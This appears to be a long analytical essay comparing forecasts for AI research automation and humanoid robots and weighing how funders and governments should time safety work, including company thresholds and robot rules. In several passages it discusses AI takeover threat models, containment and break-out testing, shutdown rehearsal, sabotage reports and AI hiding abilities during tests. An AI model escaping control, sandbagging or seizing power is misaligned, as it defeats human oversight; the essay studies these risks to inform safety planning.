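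Those dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it had. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, so it doesn't reach 50% until after 2050.

This panel's forecast is evidence against the view that physical work explains most of the disagreement over dates. The panel left out physical occupations, but its median is 20 years later than the Metaculus date for an AI that can build a model car. It is also later than 2042, the date AI researchers gave in a recent AI Impacts survey for machines that can do all tasks, including physical ones. The panel's standard is very high, since an AI that beat most lawyers and accountants but not most diplomats would fail. Its members may also expect slower progress than Metaculus users do. The effect of adding physical work is easier to see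 when one person gives dates for both kinds of milestone.

### Cotra's six milestones

Cotra does this for AI research and for AI production, which covers everything needed to make and run AI, including chip factories and power stations. She argues in Planned Obsolescence that the closer people think powerful AI is, the more carefully they have to define it. For someone who expects it within a few years, a different definition can easily double or triple the wait.

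She defines three thresholds by asking what would happen to output if people stopped working. Today, farming output would fall to zero, because tractors and combine harvesters need people to operate them. A field of work reaches adequacy when machines alone could produce at least something, however slowly and badly. It reaches parity when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left, as is already the case in chess.

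Parity requires more than machines doing half the work. Farm output would probably fall by well over 90% without tractors and other machines, but it would fall by 100% without people, so farming has not reached even adequacy.

Cotra's expected dates are below. The two parity dates are medians that Redwood Research reports. The others come from her early 2026 description of the order of the milestones and the gaps between them.

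| Threshold | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy: machines could keep going without people | By about 2028 | After research supremacy |
| Parity: losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Supremacy: output would rise without people | About 2031 | After production parity |

She thinks AI may already be close to adequacy at AI research. She guesses that a company run entirely by today's AI agents would get stuck within weeks, but she is not certain, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still make a little progress over several years. Probably nobody will notice when AI reaches this threshold, because no company would hand over its research to agents that could barely do it.

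She expects that at research parity, the equivalent of millions of researchers would be working on AI instead of thousands, which would bring research supremacy within another year. The resulting systems could learn new skills, including how to control robots and make chips, from far less data than today's AI needs. She thinks automating production would then mainly require introducing the AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. By production supremacy, every country would depend on a fully automated military, and AI systems could trivially take over the world if they wanted to.

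Greenblatt uses nearly the same definition of parity. His median is early 2031 for AI research and late 2034 for AI production, which he expands to include winning wars. Moving from research to physical production therefore adds about two and a half years to Cotra's median and almost four to Greenblatt's.

The actual wait could be shorter than these gaps suggest. Each stage has some chance of taking a very long time, and a delay in either one postpones the later milestone, which pushes its median back. Greenblatt's median for AI that surpasses the top experts in every kind of remote work is about 3.5 years after his median for research parity. But if research parity came before 2035, he would expect the second milestone only about 1.75 years later. Subtracting one published date from another could therefore lead a government to expect more time than it will have.

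### Why Cotra and Lee are decades apart

Cotra expects self-sufficient AI, the milestone that demands the most physical work, far sooner than Lee does. In January 2026, she considered it plausible within five to ten years, and in her conversation with Lee, she says it is more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, or about 2076, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

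They disagree much less about thinking. Lee has said he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. He expects the delay to come from building robot bodies and making them reliable, cheap and numerous.

His intuition comes from reporting on robots that worked but spread slowly. Six years before the conversation, he visited a university where a company called Starship was delivering lunches with simple wheeled robots that drove at four miles an hour. They seemed useful, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profits held them back. He drew a similar lesson from self-driving cars. Ten years ago, Waymo's software could already handle 99% of cases, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

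Lee thinks that even after engineers build a humanoid robot with all the abilities of a person, it would take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion that were affordable and easy to repair. He also suspects that some human abilities depend on biology. For example, a robot with a damaged metal finger needs a spare part because metal doesn't heal the way a cut finger does. Engineers have built aircraft that outperform birds in some ways, but they are far from building one that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch.

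Cotra bases her reply on how AI learned to do office work. Programmers first wrote separate programs for arithmetic and chess. Then broadly trained models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time. She expects robots to follow the same pattern, with general-purpose machines eventually taking over the varied jobs that specialised ones cannot do. Her ten-year forecast also allows for the route through tiny self-replicating machines, which Lee thinks might take decades of research.

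Her own dates are not fully consistent. In the conversation she calls hers a "10-year 50% forecast", which points to about 2036. But her median for production parity, which would require AI production to be able to run without people, is mid-2032. Perhaps she was using a round number, or perhaps she thinks keeping production going after every human had died would be harder than reaching parity. Either way, a difference of three or four years between such forecasts is too small to read much into.

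Cotra and Lee disagree partly about how fast robot production can grow. Cotra asked whether Lee would extrapolate the trend if everyone agreed that the robots' bodies were good enough and output was doubling every year. Lee accepted that factories follow a predictable path once mass production has begun, but did not think this would solve the repair problem.

According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and production was doubling every six months. Reaching 100 million a year would take between 12 and 13 more doublings.

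| Time for production to double | When it would reach 100 million robots a year |
|---|---|
| Six months | About 2032 |
| One year | About 2038 |
| Two years | About 2050 |

The first row is close to Cotra's date for production parity. The last row is based on how quickly sales of solar panels and electric cars doubled, and its date is more than 20 years away, as Lee would expect. Epoch AI warns that today's growth is probably unusual, because it starts from tiny numbers and most buyers want robots for research or marketing. But it also finds that the number of humanoids is growing faster than the numbers of many other products did at a similar stage. If people start buying humanoids for useful work, manufacturers will have a reason to invest in automated production lines, which could sustain the growth.

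Cotra says she would push back her date for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years. She would also conclude that progress was slower than she expected if machines were not taking over more of the work in chip factories and power stations. She wants to know why robot hands are still poor. If $100 million would be enough to build a great one, the obstacle may be lack of profit rather than lack of knowledge.

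Lee would move his date earlier if the number of humanoids rose rapidly, even if they were not very good. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to suit them, for example by adding bigger knobs. He would pay particular attention to cost and ease of repair.

The rapid growth in shipments during 2026 supports Cotra's view only slightly, because few of these robots do much useful work yet. Lee's test would be much more convincing if it counted only robots doing paid work without a hidden operator and recorded how long they ran between repairs.

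### How good the forecasts have been

The oldest useful forecasts here come from a 2016 survey of researchers at major AI conferences. Slate Star Codex reports that 352 of the 1,634 people contacted replied. They gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2062. When the question was about every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2139. The two questions were meant to be basically the same, so the wording alone moved the answer by 77 years.

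The answers on single tasks are easier to check. The researchers expected AI to write high-school essays in about ten years, do original high-level mathematics in nearly fifty and do AI research in 80. Chatbots were writing passable essays well before 2026. If Christiano is right about the recent advances in mathematics, AI reached that level almost four decades ahead of the forecast. AI cannot yet do AI research without people, but it already does a growing share of that work, which the researchers expected machines to master around 2096.

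Slate Star Codex suggests that the researchers predicted AI would automate their own job last because they knew its difficulties, while a novelist's job looked simple to them as outsiders. If so, they might also underestimate the difficulty of physical work such as rewiring a house, which few of them have done, and expect robots too soon.

More recent forecasters have also underestimated AI on cognitive tests. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Greenblatt had expected AI to handle programming tasks about four times as long as those in METR's tests if the results were easy to check and the tasks needed no new ideas, but the figure now seems to be about 20 times. In 2020, Cotra estimated that AGI would arrive in 2050, roughly two decades later than her current dates for parity.

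But some forecasters have expected faster progress than has occurred. The AI Futures Project has compared its detailed scenario, *AI 2027*, with events since publication and finds that AI has progressed at about 70% to 90% of the predicted speed. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The scenario also predicted that by mid-2026 China would combine its AI projects and give priority to acquiring computing power, but there is no sign of this. The group's earlier model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, which is slightly more capable than an automated coder. Lifland distrusted that model at the time. His own median was 2030, which he now thinks looks closer to the truth.

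The record is therefore good evidence that typical experts have underestimated how fast AI would improve on cognitive tests, but weaker evidence about people who already expected rapid progress. Moving the earliest available forecast even earlier would be a mistake.

The best-known robotics prediction in the 2016 survey was that robots would outrun people over five kilometres in about 12 years, or around 2028. A robot has already beaten the human record over 100 metres. Batteries and heat are bigger problems in a longer race, so the sprint result isn't conclusive, but the forecast looks more likely to be too late than too early. Robots also managed most of Holson's household tasks sooner than he expected.

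Those are demonstrations, and robots have tended to reach everyday use later than forecast. Lee's delivery robots did not spread as he expected, and self-driving taxis are still expanding city by city years after the software seemed nearly ready. He remembers these few cases partly because they disappointed him, so they do not prove that useful robots will always be late. They do show that beating a forecast for a single race or household task is weak evidence of when robots will do a job every day.

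Robot forecasts have therefore not consistently erred in one direction, as typical experts' forecasts about cognitive tests have. Planners have good reason to think the panel's 2050 date is late for AI that only has to think, but no comparable reason to shorten Lee's 50 years by the same proportion. Forecasting sites could provide better evidence by replacing the model Ferrari question with questions about ordinary work, such as when 100,000 humanoids will each complete 2,000 hours of paid work in a year without a remote operator.

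## How forecast dates should change what is done first

A funder's first priority should depend on how long the safety work takes as well as when each milestone will arrive, so the nearest milestone does not automatically come first. Suppose everyone knew that useful household robots would arrive in 2029 and superintelligence in 2034. If engineers could write and test a safety standard for the robots in a year, they could wait until 2028 to start. But researchers would have to start today on a method of controlling superintelligence if it took eight years to develop.

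Forecast dates mainly help a funder judge what would be lost by starting safety work late. The funder also needs to know how much harm each milestone could cause, how much the work would reduce that harm, and whether someone else will do the work anyway.

### What a late start costs

Suppose a team needs a lead time of three years to prepare for a milestone. If it starts today, its work will be ready at the end of year three. If it starts three years late, the work will be ready at the end of year six. The delay does damage only if the milestone arrives in years four to six, because the work would be too late for an earlier milestone and ready for a later one in either case.

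Suppose the chance of that is 20% for superintelligence and 5% for human-level robots in large numbers. If both would do the same amount of harm, and a project on either would prevent the same share of it, the expected harm from the delay is four times as great for superintelligence. The funder can work this out without knowing which milestone will come first.

A nearer forecast can make a slow project less urgent. Suppose a breakthrough raises the chance of superintelligence within three years from 30% to 60%, while the chance for years four to six falls from 20% to 15%. A three-year project now has only a 40% chance of being ready in time, down from 70%. Starting it late also loses less, because superintelligence is less likely to arrive in the three years after the project would have finished. It would be better to put more effort into measures that take weeks or months, such as cutting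 test agents off from the internet, securing models against theft and rehearsing how to shut down a runaway system. Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is mainly an argument for measures like these.

### When robots come first

A funder can compare projects that differ in other ways by multiplying the chance that the milestone arrives in years four to six by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm the project would prevent. Harm in the table is in arbitrary units and starts at 100 for both milestones.

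| Invented case | Cost of delaying superintelligence work | Cost of delaying robot work |
|---|---|---|
| Equal harm, and each project prevents 10% of it | 20% × 100 × 10% = 2.0 | 5% × 100 × 10% = 0.5 |
| The robot project prevents 50% | 2.0 | 5% × 100 × 50% = 2.5 |
| The robot project prevents 50%, but superintelligence does ten times the harm | 20% × 1,000 × 10% = 20.0 | 2.5 |
| The same, but the superintelligence project prevents only 1% | 20% × 1,000 × 1% = 2.0 | 2.5 |
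| Equal harm and 10% prevention, but from crude armed robots with a 60% chance of arriving in those years | 2.0 | 60% × 100 × 10% = 6.0 |

Safety work on robots takes priority when it is five times as effective as work on superintelligence and the harms are equal. A gap that large is easy to believe, since engineers can test an off switch on a real robot, while nobody has a superintelligence to test. But if superintelligence could do ten times the harm, robot work takes priority only if work on superintelligence achieves almost nothing.

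Crude armed robots may be the most realistic reason to put robots first, since machines far short of human level could help someone seize power and may arrive much sooner than human-level ones.

The result also depends on how much of the work others would do. If manufacturers would do four fifths of the robot work themselves to avoid lawsuits, the loss from delaying a funder's contribution would fall from 2.5 to 0.5. Outside money would probably achieve more by helping to stop robots from obeying a general who is planning a coup, because manufacturers have less reason to prevent that than to stop a robot from falling on a customer.

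The tenfold difference in harm is also disputable. People who count all the generations that extinction would prevent can get far larger multiples. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that such calculations often go wrong, for example by ignoring background risk. A civilisation that survived superintelligence might still die in a plague a century later, so saving it once does not secure its whole future. He finds that correcting the mistakes puts the value of reducing existential risk substantially below the leading estimates. This lowers the value of preventing extinction from any cause, including robots, so it strengthens the case for robot work mainly where that work aims to prevent injuries or coups. The stakes remain large even after the corrections, because extinction would kill the eight billion people alive today.

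### What waiting can improve

So far the example assumes that work done today is as good as work done in three years. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 paper by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, explains why it may be worse. Existential risks threaten extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. Ord wrote that people are nearsighted about distant risks, and that somebody who spends ten years making a certain kind of AI safer might learn that it was the wrong kind, or that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

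To include this effect in the invented example, suppose superintelligence has a 30% chance of arriving within three years, 20% in years four to six and 50% later. A three-year project that starts now will be ready in time in 70% of cases, and one that starts three years late in 50%, so the late project would have to be 40% better to make up for the delay. For human-level robots, suppose the chances are 2%, 5% and 93%. The project will then be ready in time in 98% of cases if it starts now and 93% if it starts late, so the late project needs to be only about 5% better. Three more years could easily bring that much improvement, because engineers would know what the robots looked like and where people were using them.

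Some work is less valuable the later it is done, whatever the forecast dates are. Ord's example is setting a course, because people heading the wrong way should find out early. Cotra's proposal to map which jobs in chip factories still need people is work of this kind. The mapping would be fairly cheap and could redirect much larger sums. Training and recruitment also bring benefits for longer if they happen early. Ord thought one hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of later work, though he warned that fast growth could dilute the movement's values or cause it to collapse.

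Ord was least sure about what he calls serial depth, meaning work whose stages must be done in order, like building the floors of a skyscraper. Adding researchers cannot shorten such work much. For example, testing whether an AI stays honest over five years of use takes five years, however many people run the test. But Ord found that the examples in the business literature involved a couple of years at most, which was a weak reason to start decades ahead.

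When he wrote, surveyed experts expected human-level AI in 25 to 35 years. He recommended spending a decade on setting the course, training and growth, followed by more research on specific risks. That decade is now over and most forecasts have moved closer, so the same reasoning supports much more direct research on superintelligence today. If Lee is right that human-level robots are decades away, the same reasoning still supports training the first researchers in that area and working out which problems matter.

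### How many others will help

If human-level AI arrives early, fewer people will have time to work on safety before it does. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) tried to measure how much this matters by comparing safety work useful if human-level AI arrives by 2035 with work useful if it arrives between 2035 and 2085. He argued that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the work done. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, so each added researcher helps ten times as much in the smaller group.

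His first model estimates the direct value of an extra unit of work:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Extra work on a problem is worth more if we are more likely to face the problem, if today's work will be more relevant to it, and if less total work will have been done on it by the time people need a solution. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate these factors for AI coming soon and AI coming later. The median answers were that AI soon was 0.22 times as likely as AI later, that work on it would be 1.5 times as relevant, and that AI later would receive ten times as much work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on AI soon was worth about three times as much as extra work on AI later, even though AI soon was less likely.

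The second model assumes that work attracts more work, so raising the total done so far by 1% keeps it 1% higher permanently. The arrival date then no longer matters, and extra work helps a small field most because it adds a larger percentage to the total. The median estimate was that AI later had already received three times as much work as AI soon. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so in this model work on AI later is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on AI soon.

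Cotton-Barratt deliberately made the models err in opposite directions, and he concluded that neither problem was hugely more important than the other. The estimates can't support much more than that, because only five people guessed how much more work AI would later receive, and their answers ran from 1.4 to 30 times. With the other medians unchanged, the first model's result could range from about 0.5 to 10.

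The estimate that most needs revision is 0.22, the ratio of the probability that AGI arrives in the next 20 years to the probability that it arrives in the 50 years after that. Many forecasters now think the first is at least as likely as the second. A ratio of 1 would raise the first model's result to 15 and the second's to 3. But far more people now prepare for early arrival than in 2015, so AI later presumably no longer gets ten times as much total work. If it gets three times as much, the first model would give 4.5.

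The same formula can compare robots with superintelligence. In it, r counts all the work that people will do before the deadline, including work by people who have not yet joined the field, so a problem that looks neglected today can still get plenty of attention before it becomes serious. Häon and Stocking found very little research on robot safety, which seems to favour working on robots first. But if human-level robots come in the 2040s, after years of visible accidents, thousands of engineers, insurers and inspectors will have worked on their safety by then. If superintelligence comes in the early 2030s, far fewer people will have had time to work on it.

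### The dispute over planning for early arrival

Some safety researchers conclude that most people should plan for AI to arrive within a few years. They argue that work based on this assumption is more concrete, because the companies and methods will be much like today's, and that it can remove more risk, because early arrival is more dangerous. They also expect the work to stay useful if AI comes later. For example, a better way to monitor agents would still be worth having in 2040.

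Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) challenges part of this argument. It compares how much good the same person could do if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. A later date allows more time to train people and save money. The effective altruism community, which supports much of this work, has grown by about 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027.

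The note also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30% to 50% more if automation came in 2035 than if it came in 2027, largely because a sudden early change could put extreme power into a few hands. On the higher figure, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as cutting it by 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet that standard. Funders probably can't, because new organisations take time to hire and train people, and it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two. For work that improves the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, Forethought tentatively favours planning for AI that is more than ten years away.

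The authors admit that they might have got a different ranking with a slightly different model, or on a different day, so the 30% to 50% is weak evidence. Their advice to researchers and funders is more convincing because it depends mostly on how long hiring and training take. A researcher who already knows how to test AI agents should probably do that now, while a foundation can also fund doctorates in robot safety.

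In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord objects to choosing between early and late arrival of transformative AI, which he defines loosely as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the pace of science. He gives an 80% chance that it will come between 3 and 100 years from now. He argues that this uncertainty does not entitle governments to assume whichever date suits them, just as a 20% chance of an eruption next year does not entitle a mayor to ignore the volcano beside the town.

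His own decision about whether to write a book is much like the invented example. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving before then, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for the risk that the results come too late.

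The 80% figure is probably too high for comparing the book with more immediate work. The early cases have the fewest helpers, so an hour spent on them may do more good. Ord accepts this and says the neglect of direct work can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. He still thinks that governments prepare too little for early arrival, and that people already working on AI safety may prepare for it too much.

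Wrongly expecting early arrival also has drawbacks. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that if a danger had a 1% chance of coming soon, then in most of the cases where it didn't come, people would later think the chance had been almost zero, and the work would look silly. Warnings that seem to have been wrong could make it harder to get attention when the danger is close. Ord adds that people in a hurry may compromise their principles to please whoever currently runs the leading companies or the government. People can also use belief in early arrival as an excuse for building dangerous AI quickly, arguing that a careful company should get there first.

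Ord told Wiblin (2026) that he would rather have different people specialise in different dates. If transformative AI is two years away, there is no point in starting a European alternative to American AI, but if it is ten years away, that could be the most important project. An individual can reasonably plan for either date, but if the whole field planned for the same one and it turned out to be wrong, the field would have nothing ready.

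### When it becomes too late

All these calculations need a deadline, and the point of no return may be a better one than the arrival of superintelligence. Kokotajlo argues for this deadline in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, defining it as the point when people trying to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. It could come years before AI holds any political power or familiar signs appear, such as world output doubling in four years.

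None of his three examples requires robots. In the first, a company has a superhuman AI confined to its computers, and nobody knows how to make it safe. Rival companies will soon build and release their own, and there is not enough time to persuade them to stop. In the second, weaker AI has spread through the economy and makes so much money that politicians will not restrict it. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has divided the public so badly that no government can agree on a response.

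Kokotajlo allows that people might lose influence gradually, in which case no single date would mark the point of no return. People who started late would then have less influence to work with, even if superintelligence arrived long after year six. If they lost 20% of their remaining influence each year (an invented rate), they would lose almost half of it during a three-year wait.

Cotton-Barratt later considered which stage of AI development is most dangerous, which neither the 2015 models nor the point of no return identifies. He used the idea of a safety tax, the investment in safety needed to keep a technology of a given power safe. He thinks the tax is low for early AGI, because systems about as clever as people would struggle to build a secret power base or run their own leading laboratory. He also expects it to be fairly low for very strong superintelligence, because by then researchers,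 with help from AI, would have worked out how to design safe minds. On this view, the danger peaks in between, with mild to moderate superintelligence.

Part of the reason is that, in the middle period, AI may be far better than people at some kinds of research and not at others. Work on making AI more powerful may be easier to automate because it has clearer measures of success, while safety work may call for philosophical judgment. If so, AI will speed up work on capabilities before it speeds up work on safety. People could reduce the extra work that safety requires by automating safety research first, or make that work easier to take on by using AI to help rival companies and countries reach agreements.

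Cotton-Barratt says he is not very confident in this picture, and its starting point conflicts with Karnofsky's takeover scenario, in which AI no smarter than people wins through numbers. Large fleets of robots would also make early AGI more dangerous by giving it the power base it would otherwise lack, and so might bring the peak forward. The picture still provides a useful deadline for slow political work. An agreement that takes five years to negotiate needs to be in force before mild superintelligence arrives, and people should not count on AI to negotiate it for them.

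### Milestones as triggers

A government can decide in advance what it will do when AI reaches a given milestone, even if people cannot predict or agree on when that will happen. For example, it might announce that companies must admit outside inspectors once AI agents can complete a certain share of research tasks without help.

Even experts with excellent information misjudge dates. On 14 January 2026, Cotra made forecasts for that year. About a month later, she thought the ones for software engineering were already much too conservative, as she explains in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). A law that took effect in a year chosen from such forecasts could easily come too late, or burden companies long before it was needed.

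A trigger has to come early enough for people to notice it, agree that it has happened and carry out the response before the point of no return. In the following invented timeline, the response takes three years and the point of no return is at the end of year five.

| Trigger | When it happens | When the response is ready |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents complete half of week-long research tasks without help | End of year 1 | End of year 4, one year early |
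| AI does nearly all the research at a leading company | End of year 4 | End of year 7, two years late |
| A million human-level robots are in paid work | End of year 8 | End of year 11, six years late |

In this example, waiting for fully automated AI research is too late. Governments can respond faster if they do the slow parts in advance. The mayor beside the volcano can widen the road and rehearse an evacuation now, then move people at the first tremors. Similarly, a parliament can pass a law, train inspectors and decide who will do the measuring, so that the response to a trigger takes weeks instead of years. Work that nobody can shorten this way, such as basic research on controlling superintelligence, has to start without waiting for a trigger.

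Sensitive triggers cause false alarms, so the response should match the strength of the evidence. A government could order an extra inspection after a single worrying test result, because an unnecessary inspection does little harm. Halting all training would need stronger evidence. Outsiders should take the measurements, since a company that would face new restrictions for crossing a threshold has a reason to conclude that it hasn't.

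### Why a robot trigger could come too late

A robot boom is a risky trigger because it could easily come after the changes that matter. In Forethought's 2027 case, AI research becomes fully automated while most industries outside software still make limited use of AI. Binder's model also puts the robot boom after AGI. Robots are attractive as a trigger because everyone can see them, whereas progress inside an AI company is largely hidden.

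In his interview with Wiblin, Ord suggests another source of delay. A superintelligence trained in a data centre might resemble an extraordinarily bright graduate who has never had a job. It could be the best entry-level applicant in any profession but lack the experience to run Apple. He thinks it could take six months to 20 years to gain senior-level competence, depending on the job. People who judge AI by its effects on ordinary workplaces might therefore see little change even after a system far cleverer than them exists.

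That delay could also give people more time if the system needed the same experience to take over the world. But a superintelligence could be dangerous without being a good chief executive. Skill at hacking or designing other AI systems depends less on years of office experience, and the locked-up AI in Kokotajlo's example needs no experience of the outside world.

A trigger based on robots would work better in Davidson and colleagues' gradual scenario, in which AI needs automated mines and chip factories before it can become vastly superhuman. Since nobody knows which scenario will occur, a government could act as soon as either AI research or chip production reaches a set level of automation. The number of robots in theme parks would be almost no help in measuring either.

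Robot milestones are more useful as triggers for rules about robots. For example, a rule could require chip factories to keep enough trained staff to stop the machines by hand once they need only half as many people per chip. Rules for military robots need an earlier trigger, such as an army's first request for bids, so that they apply before anyone commands the robots.

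## What laws, companies and public attention treat as the priority

Some triggers of this kind already exist. The largest AI companies have said they will add safeguards when their models reach certain abilities, and governments have begun to write rules for robots that move among people. The company policies cover software, but the robot rules mostly cover the machine's body or the country where it was built, and they barely address the AI that decides what the robot does.

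### The thresholds in company policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company also lists dangers it cannot yet measure well, including AI that copies itself and runs independently, and AI that hides its abilities during tests.

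Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) combines a list of safety goals with regular reports on the risks its models pose. It has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for the automation of AI research. In the 2025 version, Anthropic kept cyberattacks under study but set no formal threshold for them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised in September 2025, covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation of people. It also includes a tentative approach to models that might resist human control.

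A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for AI research when AI doubles the speed of progress, so that two years of improvement at the 2018 to 2024 pace take only one. In its record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that this means progress in AI's abilities overall, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not count. Reports from staff who felt 12 times as productive with AI therefore do not show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

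METR's investigation is more relevant. If AI caused about 80% of the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR found, AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. That estimate is uncertain, and METR compared different years than the policy does, but 1.7 is close enough to two that the choice of baseline could determine whether the figure reaches two.

None of these companies has a category for robotics, although Google DeepMind develops AI for robots. OpenAI's criteria suggest a reason. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A robot that drops a crate on a worker can injure or kill one person, but factories have had such accidents for decades, so the risk is not net new. Robots' dangers are also hard to measure because robots lack an accepted test like METR's.

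A million household robots that one attacker could take over would come much closer to meeting the criteria, since the harm could be sudden, severe and new. The cyber threshold covers part of this danger, because an AI would need hacking skills to seize other people's robots. But it would not cover an AI that the manufacturer had installed to control the robots, because that AI would not need to hack anything.

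### What crossing a threshold triggers

OpenAI uses two levels. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical also needs them during development. For cyberattacks, a High rating calls for better protection against model theft and measures to stop customers from misusing the model. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reported in 2025 that the company had not yet specified what it would do about a Critical rating.

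In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published within two weeks, gave Astra and the Hugging Face attack as the two reasons for strengthening the company's monitoring, alignment and containment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused its largest planned training run of one type while it improved its safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

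On September 1, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, a rating it had never given a model before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI can still release a model it rates Critical. In November it gave that rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for finding and exploiting security flaws, and released it to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of these flaws were previously unknown. OpenAI says it has reported 304 critical findings to Linux's maintainers, with proposed fixes. Restricting access gives defenders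 a head start only until another company or a thief has a similar model.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to break out so that staff can find weaknesses. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases, and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

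It is hard to tell how much of this the threshold caused, because the Hugging Face attack happened a few weeks before the first announcement about Astra. Safeguards tied only to a model's release would not have stopped the attack, since most of the agents ran on an internal research model. That accident may have done as much as the framework to bring safeguards into the research stage.

Anthropic has also had trouble with uncertain measurements. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It therefore published a report on whether the model might sabotage people's work, even though the threshold did not require one. Both companies took precautions before they were sure a model had crossed a threshold, which is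 sensible when tests don't keep up with models' abilities.

The companies still write these policies themselves and can revise them as their models approach a limit. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers, but no law requires Anthropic to keep this arrangement.

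### Rules for falls and crushing

Robot makers have to meet safety rules that are much older than modern AI. In the European Union, a new Machinery Regulation is due to replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Like the directive, it requires manufacturers to guard against machines that crush or trap people or tip over. To address newer dangers, manufacturers must also protect safety controls against tampering, and if a machine's behaviour evolves through learning, its controls must keep it within a defined task and space. If such a learning system performs a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping the machine, an outside body has to assess it.

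These rules suit machines that do one job in one place. The maker of a packing robot can define its task and mark its working area on the floor. But a general-purpose household robot might cook, lift a child and carry bleach in the same afternoon, so restricting it to its "defined task" would rule out very little.

Alt and colleagues make a related criticism of existing safety rules, which try to prevent robots from hitting people hard enough to hurt them. Under these rules, most jobs that involve contact need fences or similar equipment, which would defeat the purpose of a robot helper. Alt and colleagues also note that the EU's AI Act treats most advanced physical AI as high-risk and requires monitoring, human oversight and cybersecurity, but engineers do not yet have good ways to provide these in robots.

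Two-legged robots need their own safety standard because they may fall on someone when they lose power. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has been preparing one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively balance to stay upright, but it was still a working draft in 2025. A good standard could specify how a robot should lower itself to the ground in an emergency and how much room to leave around it. This would be useful for every humanoid in a warehouse, but meeting the standard would not show whether the AI had a good reason to approach someone.

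### The American import ban

The United States has restricted robots mainly because of where they are made. On July 28, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves most electronic devices for sale, barred new models of foreign-made mobile robots unless the Department of War exempts them. The rule applies to robots from every foreign country, though China was probably the main target. CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products* and other reports presented it as a move against China.

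The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) cites national security officials' fears that dependence on foreign suppliers could disrupt the economy, and that attackers could use connected robots to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots". A security flaw in 2026 made such spying possible by exposing camera feeds and maps of home interiors from thousands of household robots.

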